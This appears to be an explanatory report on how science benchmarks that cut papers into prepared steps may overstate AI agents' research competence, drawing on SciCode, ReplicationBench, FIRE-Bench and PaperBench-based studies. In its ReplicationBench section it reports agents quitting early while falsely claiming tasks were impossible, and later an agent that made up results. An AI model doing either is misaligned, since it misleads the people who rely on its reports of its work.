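# Why benchmarks built from pre-extracted task steps may overstate AI agents' competence at scientific work

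## What science benchmarks measure and what the argument claims

AI agents now do a good deal of computational work for scientists, such as cleaning data, writing analysis code and running simulations. Researchers measure how well agents do this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Many science benchmarks take their tasks from published research projects. The designers isolate one step of the work in a paper, write it up with its inputs and required output, and score whether the agent gets it right. Critics object that an agent can do well on these pre-extracted steps and still be unable to carry out the project they came from, because the designers have already done some of the hardest work. It is hard to state this objection precisely enough for evidence to settle it.

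### Agents, harnesses and scores

In this literature, an agent is a language model that can run code, use tools and act over many turns toward a goal. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a terminal, files, some working memory and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code and Codex are two widely used harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

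*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on the same 98 tasks from laboratory science. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 46.97 in Claude Code and 32.85 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex, averaging 37.59 against 22.12 in Claude Code. Changing the harness alone therefore moved each of these models' scores by about 15 points, which is large given that the best agent in the study averaged 57.38. This means that results from a step test and a whole-project test can't be compared if the tests used different harnesses.

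A benchmark task has defined inputs and a success criterion, and a grader scores the output. The grader can be a short script that compares a number with a reference solution (an expert's worked answer) or another language model with a list of criteria. The specification is everything the task text fixes in advance (the data, method, parameters, output format and pass mark). Most of the dispute is about how much of a research project the specification includes.

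### What it takes to reproduce a paper

Many whole-project tests ask the agent to reproduce a paper's published results by following its method. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses narrower definitions, in which reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability means getting them from new data. Benchmark designers use both words more loosely. They often withhold the original code, so the agent has to rebuild it, and the astrophysics benchmark *ReplicationBench* (2025) uses "replication" in its name instead of "reproduction".

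People find this work hard too. In *Learning from reproducing computational results*, Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the results of seven computational articles, spending up to 40 hours on each. They broke the figures and tables into separate computational experiments, surveyed the available code and data, wrote or repaired the missing code, and scripted the whole process to regenerate the figures. In an earlier round, they spent up to four hours on each of 55 articles and recovered some results from 18 but complete results from none. They concluded, among other things, that a theoretical description of a method does not determine how to implement it.

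Suppose a team of ecologists reports that reed warblers reach Europe 1.8 days earlier for each degree Celsius of spring warming, with a standard error of 0.3. Their evidence is 35 years of records from ringing stations, where volunteers catch birds in nets, ring them and release them. The article is twelve pages long and the supplement is thirty. The capture records and temperature data are public, but the code is not.

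A doctoral student sets out to reproduce the 1.8. She reads the article and finds that the methods section doesn't define "spring temperature", though a figure caption mentions March and April. "Arrival" seems to mean the first bird of the year. She starts with one station instead of processing them all, because the supplement includes a plot of its yearly arrival dates and she can check her own against it. Hers come out about a week too early. She returns to the supplement and finds that arrival is defined there as the day on which captures pass 5 percent of the season's total. The study used this definition because the stations put up more nets over the decades, and more nets catch an earlier first bird regardless of the climate.

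With that fixed, she runs all the stations and gets 2.4 days per degree. The code raises no error and the result looks plausible. But she has 38 stations, and the paper's results table has 31. In a footnote, the authors say they dropped stations with fewer than fifteen years of records. She drops them too and gets 1.9 days per degree.

She has to judge for herself whether 1.9 is close enough to the published result, because nobody has given her a threshold. The temperature data's maintainers have revised it since the paper came out, which could account for a small difference. The paper doesn't say whether its statistical model lets the effect of temperature vary between stations, so she tries it both ways, and the result barely changes. She decides that the finding holds and stops there.

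Real papers can be much worse. In *Quantifying Reproducibility in Computational Biology*, Garijo, Kinnings and colleagues (2013) rebuilt a study that matched existing drugs to proteins of the tuberculosis bacterium. When the team wrote out three major parts of the study's method, they got fourteen steps. Some of those steps appeared only in the original authors' scripts, and some parameter settings only in their configuration files. The team judged that a reader with minimal knowledge of the field could reproduce one of the fourteen steps, and that a novice who also studied the software documentation could reproduce seven. They estimated that a novice would need 280 hours in total, including 160 to get familiar with the workflow and run the software. These figures are rough, since they are one team's estimates for one paper and the original authors were available to answer questions. Still,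 much of the effort came before or around the individual steps.

### The same project as prepared steps

Here is how a benchmark designer might write up the warbler project:

1. From the capture records of the 31 stations in the attached file, compute for each station and year the day on which captures pass 5 percent of the season's total. The output passes if every date is within one day of the reference.
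2. From the attached temperature data and station coordinates, compute the mean temperature for March and April at each station in each year. The output passes if every value is within 0.1 degrees of the reference.
3. From the attached table of arrival dates and temperatures, fit a linear model with a separate baseline for each station and one common slope. The output passes if the slope lies between 1.5 and 2.1 days earlier per degree.
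4. From the attached model results, draw arrival date against temperature. The output passes if a grading model gives it at least 60 out of 100 for likeness to the published figure.

An agent could pass all four steps without opening the paper. The words "the 31 stations" replace the footnote about fifteen years. In step 3 the agent receives the designers' correct arrival dates instead of its own (an oracle input), so a mistake in step 1 doesn't affect its later results. The list also leaves out the student's best decision, which was to start with the one station she could check.

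The invented list above exaggerates real benchmark tasks only slightly. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks extracted from 44 publications. In one, the agent must train a model to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether it has regulatory approval, then save the predictions under a given file name. An optional expert note recommends a particular way to represent the molecules. The model passes if it reaches 0.77 on a standard accuracy measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions short so that agents would have to choose their own methods, and the invented steps spell out more than those instructions do.

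### The argument in full

The critics' case comes down to this:

1. When an agent receives a prepared step, someone else has already done part of the project's work.
2. That omitted work is hard for agents, including agents that do well on the steps.
3. So a high score on steps does not license the claim that an agent can do the whole project.

The first premise is true almost by construction, and benchmarks differ only in how much work they omit. The premise is a complaint about content validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the vocabulary of that field to language-model benchmarks in general, explains content validity as whether a test's tasks represent all important aspects of what it measures.

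The second premise is an empirical claim, and it is the main point of disagreement. Strictly, the conclusion as worded doesn't need it. If a test leaves out half the work and nobody has studied how agents handle that half, the score can't support a claim about the whole. But showing that a claim is unsupported is weaker than showing that the score is too high, since agents may read supplements well. To show that step scores overstate what agents can do, critics need evidence that agents do badly on the omitted work.

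Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the extra assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone draws. On the account they adopt, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, so "overstate" here describes a conclusion drawn from the scores.

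Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of steps like the four above. If the grader works, that figure is accurate. We can infer that the agent would pass about 80 percent of new steps of the same kind if we assume that the test tasks are independent of the model (for instance, that they did not appear in its training data), that they are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them. Inferring that the agent would complete 80 percent of projects like the warbler study is a much bigger leap. For that, A must also include the assumption that the steps capture the essential parts of a project. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can be far wrong even though the score is accurate. A step benchmark therefore overstates competence only when a reader infers from it a higher success rate on whole projects than the same agent, in the same harness, would achieve.

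This definition concerns agents' level of competence, and step scores may be more reliable for ranking agents. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but kept their order. Step scores might likewise show which agent is better while giving the wrong idea of how good it is. Classifying images is very different from running a research project, though, and the order would change if some agents were much better than others at the omitted work.

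### Four possible causes

If agents score worse on whole projects than on extracted steps, the gap could come from any of the several things that extraction changes.

The agent may be unable to extract the method from the documents, which in the warbler project means finding the 5 percent rule, the March and April window and the footnote. If this is the main reason agents do worse on whole projects, an agent given the complete method in writing should do nearly as well on the whole project as on the steps.

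Alternatively, the agent may read well but plan badly, for example by processing all 38 stations before checking one, or fitting the model before looking at the data. In that case, an ordered list of stages should close most of the gap. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) made roughly this comparison in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, where they ran a study of fly behaviour with and without instructions for each stage.

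Judgement covers the decisions left after reading and planning, such as whether 1.9 is close enough to 1.8, whether seven extra stations are a minor detail or a sign of a problem, and when to stop. A published pass mark settles many of these decisions for the agent. Removing the pass mark while keeping everything else the same tests whether the agent lacks judgement.

Length differs from the other possible causes of the gap because it could make an agent fail even if the prepared steps left out none of the work. An agent given all four prepared steps in one prompt, along with the pass marks, might still lose track of an early instruction or run out of time. If the gap remains when the designers withhold nothing, the critics are right that step scores overstate competence but wrong about the reason. The reason matters in practice because a scientist can make up for an agent's poor document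 reading with a page of notes, but the notes won't shorten the project.

### Who makes the argument, and who defends the steps

Most of the critics make the argument while introducing a new benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write that cleaned inputs and well-defined steps remove "much of the judgment required in real scientific analysis". Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, object that earlier tests cover only parts of the process of getting from a physics paper to its numerical results. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIDER-BENCH*, emphasize the choices that come before the mechanical work, such as which inputs to use and which approximations are defensible. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, apply the argument to reproduction tasks, since a published paper already gives the agent its question and much of the structure of the solution.

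These are statements of motive, written by researchers with an obvious interest in finding fault with the older tests. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison table, SciWorkBench gets full marks in all five columns, and no other benchmark gets them in more than two. But many SciWorkBench tasks cover only some stages of a project, and its agents work in an environment where every necessary software library is already installed, so the first premise applies to it too, though less strongly.

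The main defence of step-level tests comes from Chen and colleagues, who were worried about exaggerated claims for AI agents. They were responding to The AI Scientist, a 2024 system whose makers presented it as automating research from the first idea to the finished paper. They reasoned that an agent that can do all that must be able to do each essential task, so researchers should test those tasks first. At the time, the best agent solved about a third of them, or 42.2 percent with OpenAI's o1-preview model. Those scores are out of date, but the reasoning still holds when an agent fails a step. An agent that cannot fit the model will not finish the warbler project, unless it finds another way to estimate the slope. Success on the steps is much weaker evidence that an agent can finish a project, so high scores on a test meant to restrain exaggerated claims can end up encouraging them.

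Other defenders claim less. *ReplicationBench* argues that a restricted task is valuable because it isolates whether the agent executes correctly and follows instructions, but concedes that it does not measure independent research design. Horstmann and colleagues consider automating single stages the more tractable goal for now. If a scientist plans the project herself and hands over only the computation of arrival dates, a score on that step is the right measure for her.

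Detailed task specifications also help make grading fair. Anthropic advises that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Otherwise an agent can fail through no fault of its own. By that standard, the designer of the warbler task should include the fifteen-year rule in the instructions. This makes the verdict fair, but the task then doesn't test whether the agent would have read the footnote.

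## How a research paper is cut into benchmark steps

Designers make many decisions when they turn a paper into tasks, including whether to mention the fifteen-year rule. The agent would otherwise have to make most of these decisions itself, and benchmarks differ widely in how many they leave to it. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) splits scientific programming problems into small functions for a model to write. *ReplicationBench* turns astrophysics papers into questions with numerical answers. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from published machine-learning studies and leaves the agent to work out how to answer them.

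### From paper to task

Benchmark designers first choose which papers to use. *ReplicationBench*'s designers accepted only peer-reviewed papers with several numerical results, complete data and an author willing to help, and the main results had to be computable in under six hours on a workstation with one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues kept studies that use only public data and models and whose core experiments finish within a day. These filters make a benchmark practical, but they also settle in advance whether the project can be done at all, which the warbler student did not know when she started.

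Next, someone has to produce the right answer. The astrophysicists who contributed to ReplicationBench supplied their own code and intermediate data, and the scientists behind SciCode wrote reference solutions. A paper can often be read in more than one way, and whoever writes the solution has to pick one. The student tried her model both ways, but a reference solution normally contains only one version.

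The designers then isolate parts of the solution, which fixes the order of the work, where each step begins and ends, and which work the test covers. Tian and colleagues point out that research involves plenty of data processing, fitting and plotting, but they had scientists select the problems that need the most scientific knowledge and reasoning. That choice is reasonable for a test of scientific knowledge, but it tends to leave out small checks between the parts, such as counting the stations and finding seven too many.

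When the designers write the instructions, they decide which facts matter. For SciCode, a scientist from a different field read each problem to check that it contained everything needed, including the physical constants. Tian and colleagues report in a footnote that most problems were too hard for the best models of the time, so they often simplified the problems and added background during revision. The final tasks are therefore easier than the original research, partly because the designers adjusted them to what models could do.

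An agent working on a *ReplicationBench* task enters its answer in a prepared data structure. If that structure has fields for an estimate and the two ends of an interval, the agent knows that it has to work out the uncertainty. The papers' authors also set a tolerance for each number, so the agent doesn't have to decide how close is close enough, as the student did.

Finally, the designers hide the answers, since an agent with the full paper could copy them. For *ReplicationBench*, a language model reproduced each manuscript in paragraph-sized chunks with the target numbers blanked out, and a model then searched the result for leaks. The designers also removed the figures. When they left the numbers in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46 percent instead of 19 percent, largely by copying.

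Hiding the answers is the one stage that can make a task harder than real reproduction. The student could check her work against the published plot and slope, but an agent with a masked manuscript cannot. If the agent fails where she succeeded, the missing checks may be part of the reason.

### Sub-problems in a fixed order

SciCode contains 80 main problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, divided into 338 sub-problems. Most of the problems come from scripts that scientists use in their own work, many of which had already contributed to publications. A typical main problem has three sub-problems, and the longest has fifteen. For each sub-problem, the model receives a description and the first lines of a Python function, with the inputs and outputs specified, then writes the rest. The grader runs the function on test inputs and compares its output with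 the reference solution's. A main problem counts as solved only if every function passes and the combined code works.

The evaluator can make this easier by adding a passage of scientific background, written by the scientists, to each sub-problem, or by giving the model the reference code for the earlier steps instead of its own. Tian and colleagues think the version without either kind of help is closest to how scientists would really use a model.

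The SciCode paper lists breaking a complex problem into simpler ones among the abilities its benchmark tests. The prompts don't support this claim, because they give the model the steps one at a time, in order, and tell it to write only the next one. This is also true when the evaluator scores whole main problems, so even a perfect main-problem score would only show that a model can carry out someone else's plan from start to finish.

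In 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0 percent of the sub-problems and 4.6 percent of the main problems without the background passages. With them, it solved 35.4 and 12.3 percent. Scores have risen a great deal since, but the two kinds are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, explains that people usually quote the sub-problem score. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve models from mid-2026 solved 45 to 60 percent of the sub-problems with background, but only 9 to 27 percent of the main problems. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* lists a similar best main-problem score of 26.2 percent in February 2026.

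Defects in the benchmark caused most of the remaining shortfall. Hu and colleagues checked all 65 problems in the test set and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct solutions. After they repaired the defects and dropped one problem that had no definite answer, the same twelve models solved 84 to 98 percent of the sub-problems and 69 to 92 percent of the main problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 98.3 and 92.2 percent. In July 2026, SciCode still made up 8 percent of Artificial Analysis' widely followed ranking of models, but *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes the ranking, no longer lists it among the nine tests.

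The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was that the reference solution relied on a convention the instructions never stated. In one matrix-factoring problem, a correct method can either flip the sign of the last column or leave it alone. The grader accepted only the flipped version, so Hu and colleagues added the convention to the instructions. For a simulation of the helium atom, they replaced a test that depended on a particular sequence of random numbers with a check that the average energy is close to the known value. Both repairs make the grading fair, but the added instruction tells the model which convention to use, while the new helium test accepts any sound simulation.

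Hu and colleagues also ran five of the models on the repaired problems without the background passages, which gives a rough measure of how much this part of the designers' help raises scores. GPT-5.5 went from solving 90.6 percent of main problems to 65.6 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 87.5 to 51.6 percent. All five models lost between 20 and 36 points. Most of these scores come from single runs, but such large drops in every model are unlikely to be noise.

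In a problem about tiny particles held in place by light, three models had to derive the equations themselves and produced three incompatible versions. One left out the stiffness of the light trap, another doubled it, and the third omitted a shift in frequency. In another problem, the main description gave an unusual form of an equation, and all three models replaced it with the textbook form. They used the given form only when the background passage repeated it at the step where it was needed.

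These results support the critics' second premise for one kind of omitted work, recalling and deriving the science. They provide no evidence about planning, because the models still received the steps in order.

### Numbers from a masked manuscript

*ReplicationBench* covers 20 papers, which its designers divided into 111 tasks. Most tasks were written by one of the original paper's authors. The agent gets the masked manuscript, the data and the tasks, and can run code for up to six hours. It earns credit for a task only if every number it submits falls within the tolerance.

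Each task has a difficulty rating from 1 to 9, based on how long an expert who didn't write the paper would need. A rating of 1 means a few minutes and 9 means several weeks. The average is 4.1, and 47 of the 111 tasks are rated 3 or lower. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, all of which are listed in the instructions. The correct answer is 864,268.

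In a task at the other end of the scale, the agent must rebuild the method a cosmological simulation uses to calculate gravity, then measure its typical error. This could take an expert weeks, but the instructions give the number of cells to divide space into, say which neighbouring cells count as near, write out the force law and number the steps. The rating measures how long a task takes, and a long task can still leave few decisions open.

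The designers tested seven models from 2025 in a simple harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an average of 22 percent, and the others scored between 14 and 19 percent. Sonnet 4.5 reached 39 percent when the designers counted only the best of several attempts at each paper, so it could do some of the tasks but not reliably. When the models had to guess without running any code, they scored at most about 8 percent, so memory of the published papers accounts for little of the result.

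Those models are more than a year old, so the 22 percent score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. It does show that prepared tasks can be hard, and a score that low is unlikely to have led anyone to overestimate the agents.

Experts found three kinds of failure in the agents' logs. Many agents gave up early, often falsely claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing. Half of o4-mini's runs lasted two minutes or less, compared with a median of 40 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. Other agents had a sound plan but wrote code that was too slow or used too much memory. A third group misunderstood the science or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, even when the instructions set out the full procedure.

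One example comes from a study of gas in galaxies, in which the researchers split the light from each galaxy into a narrow and a broad component to study the gas that produces the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this split reasonably well in the first task. The instructions for the second task told it to use the same split, but it wrote new code that fitted a single component and recorded the broad one as absent. By the fifth task it was calculating the flow of gas from a mixture of broad and narrow measurements. The code for each part looks reasonable, and it took one of the original researchers to explain what had gone wrong.

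### A question without a method

Wang and colleagues start from studies of how language models behave and represent each study as a tree. The root is the broad question, such as whether language models show social biases. The branches are narrower questions that the researchers asked along the way. The leaves are the experiments. Each leaf consists of a dataset D, a method or model M and evaluation criteria C, and corresponds to a published figure or table. GPT-5 Pro drew the trees, and human experts then checked their quality.

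Wang and colleagues pick a leaf that holds one of the paper's main results and use its parent as the task, whereas a conventional benchmark designer would use the leaf itself. The agent receives the parent question along with D and C, and it has to design the experiment itself. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information comes at the beginning or the end and lowest when it comes in the middle. The agent sees neither that answer nor the original experiment.

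They call the parent question "strictly harder" than the leaf because an agent given the leaf only has to implement a finished design, while one given the parent has to design the experiment first. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the same agents both versions. It also isn't always true, because a broader question may require a less precise answer. Suppose the warbler task were to find out whether the birds arrive earlier in warm springs. An agent that used the first bird of each year, as the student did at first, might well conclude that they do. It would be right about the direction but still fail a test that required a slope between 1.5 and 2.1 days per degree.

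To score an answer, a language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims and matches them. Precision P is the share of the agent's claims the published finding supports, and recall R is the share of the published claims the agent recovered. The score combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so an agent can't score well by making only one safe claim or by claiming everything.

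Four agents attempted the 30 main tasks, mostly in August 2025. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 46.7 out of 100 and Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. The open-source harness OpenHands averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Results varied widely, even between runs of the same agent on the same task. Three of these agents averaged below 25 on ten further tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks.

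Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning the research and drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing or running code. The agents did best when the question made the procedure obvious, as in the long-text task, where the best score was 91.7. They did badly when the answer depended on a well-designed comparison. In one study, researchers tested whether a model's medical predictions change with a patient's race. They removed every sign of race from the clinical notes and then added back a single label, so that nothing else differed. The agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two scored zero and none scored above 34.2.

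This pattern fits the critics' view that giving agents the method removes much of the difficulty. But the comparison is between different tasks, and those that call for careful controls may also be harder in other ways.

The scoring may also penalize agents for valid findings that the original researchers didn't report. Wang and colleagues checked for this and classed only 4.5 to 10.9 percent of the unsupported claims as plausible alternatives. A much larger share contradicted the published result. They count these contradictions as errors, which is probably right in most cases, but an agent that ran a different experiment could get a different answer without making a mistake.

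### What the designers supply

The table shows what the agent receives in the designs of Tian and colleagues, *ReplicationBench* and Wang and colleagues.

| | SciCode | ReplicationBench | FIRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs defined for each function | Supplied and already downloaded | Supplied |
| Method | Described step by step, with optional background | In the masked paper and the task instructions | Withheld |
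| Order of steps | Fixed | Partly fixed by the list of tasks | Left to the agent |
| Parameters | Stated in the instructions | Some in the instructions, the rest in the paper | Mostly left to the agent |
| Success test | Form of the output stated, test cases hidden | Quantities and format stated, correct values hidden | What to measure stated, published finding hidden |

FIRE-Bench gives agents the least information, but it isn't the most complete test of research. It mainly tests planning and judgement. Its agents have no paper to read, so it doesn't test whether they would overlook a detail in a footnote. *ReplicationBench* tests reading more thoroughly, because some details appear only in the manuscript, but its tasks already include much of the planning. An agent could do well on either benchmark and badly on the other.

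### Why designers cut

The most obvious reason to cut a paper into steps is to make grading automatic. A script can check a number instantly, whereas judging an entire reproduction takes an expert or a very detailed marking scheme. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, uses extensive marking schemes written by hand. ReplicationBench uses numerical answers specifically to avoid that work.

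Fairness is another reason to state conventions in the instructions. When the instructions allow several answers but the grader expects one, a correct solution can fail, as the defects in SciCode show. Before the repairs, 58 of the 64 usable problems contained at least one fault that could make a correct solution fail, even though scientists and GPT-4 had reviewed the problems in three rounds. Stating every convention is the simplest fix, but it has the same drawback as stating the fifteen-year rule.

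Cost limits the size of the tasks as well as their number. Wang and colleagues judged it too expensive to test every leaf of every tree, so they chose one central finding per paper. Running time is also a constraint, since an evaluator has to repeat each task several times for each model.

Smaller tasks also make it easier to see where an agent goes wrong. If a model fails a SciCode sub-problem after receiving correct code for all the earlier ones, the error is in that step. Small tasks can also distinguish between weak models that would all score zero on larger ones. In 2024, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B solved no main problems without help, but they solved 14.6 and 16.3 percent of the sub-problems.

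### Whole papers need preparation too

These reasons still apply when a designer sets a whole paper as the task. *ReplicationBench*'s designers describe it as a test of replicating entire papers from start to finish, which is fair compared with SciCode. But they still chose the papers, collected the data, decided which results count and fixed the form of the answers. Other benchmarks supply more. CORE-Bench, for example, also gives the agent the paper's complete code. Pre-extraction is therefore a matter of degree, and readers can't tell from the label "end-to-end" how much the designers have done.

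The choice of papers may matter as much as the instructions do. *ReplicationBench* has an extension with 11 more papers, all published in a form that regenerates the results automatically. A language model drafted the 58 tasks and experts revised them. The designers found this set slightly easier and suggested that the tidier workflows might be the reason. The evidence that it is easier is weak, since GPT-5's score rose from 18 to 25 percent but Sonnet 4.5's fell from 22 to 19, and scores can move by about 5 points from one run to the next.

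The difference between selected papers and ordinary ones is probably much larger. Articles like the 55 that Krafczyk and colleagues could not fully reproduce would be hard to include in *ReplicationBench* unless their authors supplied what was missing. The warbler study could be included only if the ecologists retrieved their unpublished code, and by then someone would probably have noticed the fifteen-year rule in a footnote.

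## Working out the method from the paper

The methods section of the warbler article left out four things that the student needed. She found three of them in a figure caption, the supplement and a footnote. The fourth, whether the statistical model lets the effect of temperature vary between stations, wasn't in the article. An agent can find the first three by reading carefully, but it could read every word and still choose the wrong model.

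### Hidden and absent information

Information is hidden if it is in the paper or its supplement but hard to find, and absent if it is in neither.

Hidden information is often spread over several places. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a machine-learning paper may define a measure in one section, name the test data in the next, give the number of trials in an appendix and list the parts of the network to examine in a figure caption. Each detail is easy to understand, but it is hard to realise that there are four to look for. Authors also describe many experiments in a single sentence. If they write that they ran every method on three sequences of tasks with ten random starting points each, and there are six methods, that sentence calls for 180 runs.

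Sources can also conflict, as the student found when her 38 stations didn't match the results table. Conflicts between a paper and its own code seem harder to spot. Liu and colleagues cite work by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which language models detected fewer than 46 percent of them.

When a paper leaves out part of its method, a researcher can sometimes work it out from the data, from the field's usual practice, or by trying the alternatives to see which comes closest to the published result. An agent can't use the last approach if the benchmark's designers have hidden that result. Sometimes only the original authors know the missing detail. For example, no solver could have derived the sign convention missing from the SciCode problem.

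Whether a paper's instructions are complete depends partly on the reader. A specialist may be able to follow an instruction like "standard settings" when no one else can.

Both kinds of gap lower an agent's score on a whole project, so either can make step scores overstate what the agent would achieve. Only a failure to find hidden information shows that the agent reads badly, because when information is absent, a human expert with the same documents would also have to guess.

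### How much the papers leave out

To measure how complete papers are, Liu and colleagues used PaperBench, whose marking schemes break the reproduction of 23 machine-learning papers into 8,921 small requirements. They compared each requirement with the paper it came from and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of the requirements. For requirements about writing code, the figure was 37.3 percent. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, accounted for 26.2 percent of the gaps.

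The 54.6 percent includes requirements that the papers specified in part, so it isn't the share of information that was absent. The requirements also vary widely in importance. In a paper on adapting language models, 71 requirements, a quarter of the total, are about computing and saving the costs of training and running the models. An agent that has to guess how to do that can still get the main result right. The comparison also covers only the papers, although 15 of the 23 have public code.

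Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 3,050 requirements from five of the papers and sorted them into ten kinds. Hyperparameters, the gap that researchers complain about most, made up 17.2 percent. Details of how to evaluate the results made up 18.5 percent, and details of which model to run on which data with which settings made up 24.1 percent. They also named the main obstacle to extracting each kind from a paper. The kinds whose details they describe as omitted, rarely specified or assumed known add up to about 17 percent. They describe the others as scattered, buried, implicit or mixed in with something else, which suggests that hidden information causes more of the trouble than the 45.4 percent figure implies.

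These shares are rough, though. A category with 24.1 percent of 3,050 requirements should contain about 735, but the study's examples for that category include one paper with roughly 1,273. Giving each category one label also doesn't reflect how much the requirements within it vary.

### Knowing the details and using them

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the conventional paper with a package of files written for agents, which separates the scientific claims, the code and its settings, the failed attempts, and the raw results. To test the idea, they had an agent build such packages for existing research, then compared agents that used the packages with agents that used conventional sources.

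They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 450 questions about the 23 PaperBench papers and seven tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning code. The conventional source for a PaperBench question was the paper and any code its authors had published. The RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a language model wrote a paper-style account of each official solution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

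| Questions | Number | Conventional sources | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, content of the paper | 230 | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| PaperBench, detailed settings | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| RE-Bench, content of the write-up | 70 | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| RE-Bench, failed attempts | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All | 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% |

The top row comes closest to testing whether an agent can find hidden information. Given the real paper, the agent already answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly, and the package added 7 points. These questions account for only about a sixth of the overall gain. Much of the rest comes from questions whose answers were partly or entirely missing from the conventional sources. For example, the paper-style accounts had no record of the failed attempts.

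The team then had agents reproduce results from the 15 papers with public code, with ten tasks per paper. The judge marked 1,743 requirements in all without knowing which source each agent had used. Hard tasks counted three times as much as easy ones. Agents with the paper and its code scored 57.4 percent, and agents with the package scored 64.4 percent. Agents with the package scored higher on eight papers, lower on two, and the same on five.

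The package improved question answering by 21 points but reproduction by only 7. This may be partly because an agent answering a question knows what to look for. "What learning rate did the authors use?" is easy to answer if the number is in an appendix, but an agent reproducing the paper has to realize for itself that it needs the number. Whoever wrote the question had already picked out that detail from the paper, much as benchmark designers pick out the steps of a task.

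Reproducing a paper also depends on more than the information an agent is given. On one paper, the agent with the package rewrote the original program in a different software framework and trained 17 models. The agent with the conventional sources struggled to get the original framework running and completed three training attempts before its budget ran out. Better documentation may have helped, but much of the difference came from how the agents handled the software. On another paper, the agent with the package lost because it made up results.

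The 7-point gain can't be attributed to extraction alone, because the experiment changed both the layout and the amount of information. The agent that built the PaperBench packages had the paper, the code and the experts' marking scheme, and the scheme contains settings and tricks that the paper omits. The judge also graded against rubric requirements, so the packages may have included some of the content being graded, which would inflate the gain. But agents with conventional sources had the original code, which probably filled many gaps in the papers and so shrank the gain.

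The two gains aren't on the same scale either, because they come from different samples and scoring rules. Liu and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they are promoting the format, but they report less favourable results too, including tasks on which the record of earlier failures held a capable agent back. The contrast between 21 and 7 points still suggests that an agent can know most of the facts about a method and fail to reproduce the result.

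### Ten tasks from particle physics

Missing information is part of the design of the benchmark that Faroughy and colleagues built. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider smash protons together and search the debris for signs of hypothetical particles. A typical search paper sets out rules for selecting promising collisions. It also predicts how many selected collisions a given hypothetical particle would cause, sorted into bins by a measured quantity such as momentum. Outside physicists often want to reproduce these predictions to use the same search to test other theories. They don't have the experimental team's software or all the details of the analysis, so they rely on public programs that only approximate that software.

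The benchmark has ten tasks from four papers by the team that runs CMS, one of the collider's detectors. The agent gets the paper, a task description, a set of simulation programs with their manuals, and a file with empty bins. It has two and a half hours and 128 processor cores to simulate collisions, apply the paper's selection rules and fill the bins with predicted counts.

One of the rules gives an idea of the reading involved. A collision must contain a photon above a certain momentum in the central part of the detector, and that photon must not point within 0.3 radians of the collision's missing momentum or of the opposite direction. The passage doesn't specify which photon to check when a collision has several, so someone had to choose. The sample code that Faroughy and colleagues print beside it sensibly checks the one with the most momentum.

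The error is the distance between the predicted and published counts, relative to the size of the published ones:

d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² )

Here ŷₖ is the agent's count in bin k and yₖ is the published count. Suppose the published counts are 2, 4, 5 and 6. Their squares add up to 81, so the denominator is 9 after taking the root. An agent that predicts 3, 5, 6 and 7 is off by one in each bin, so its error is √4/9, or 0.22. An agent that gets the pattern exactly right but uses half the correct production rate predicts 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, and its error is 4.5/9, or 0.5. Submitting all zeros gives an error of 1.

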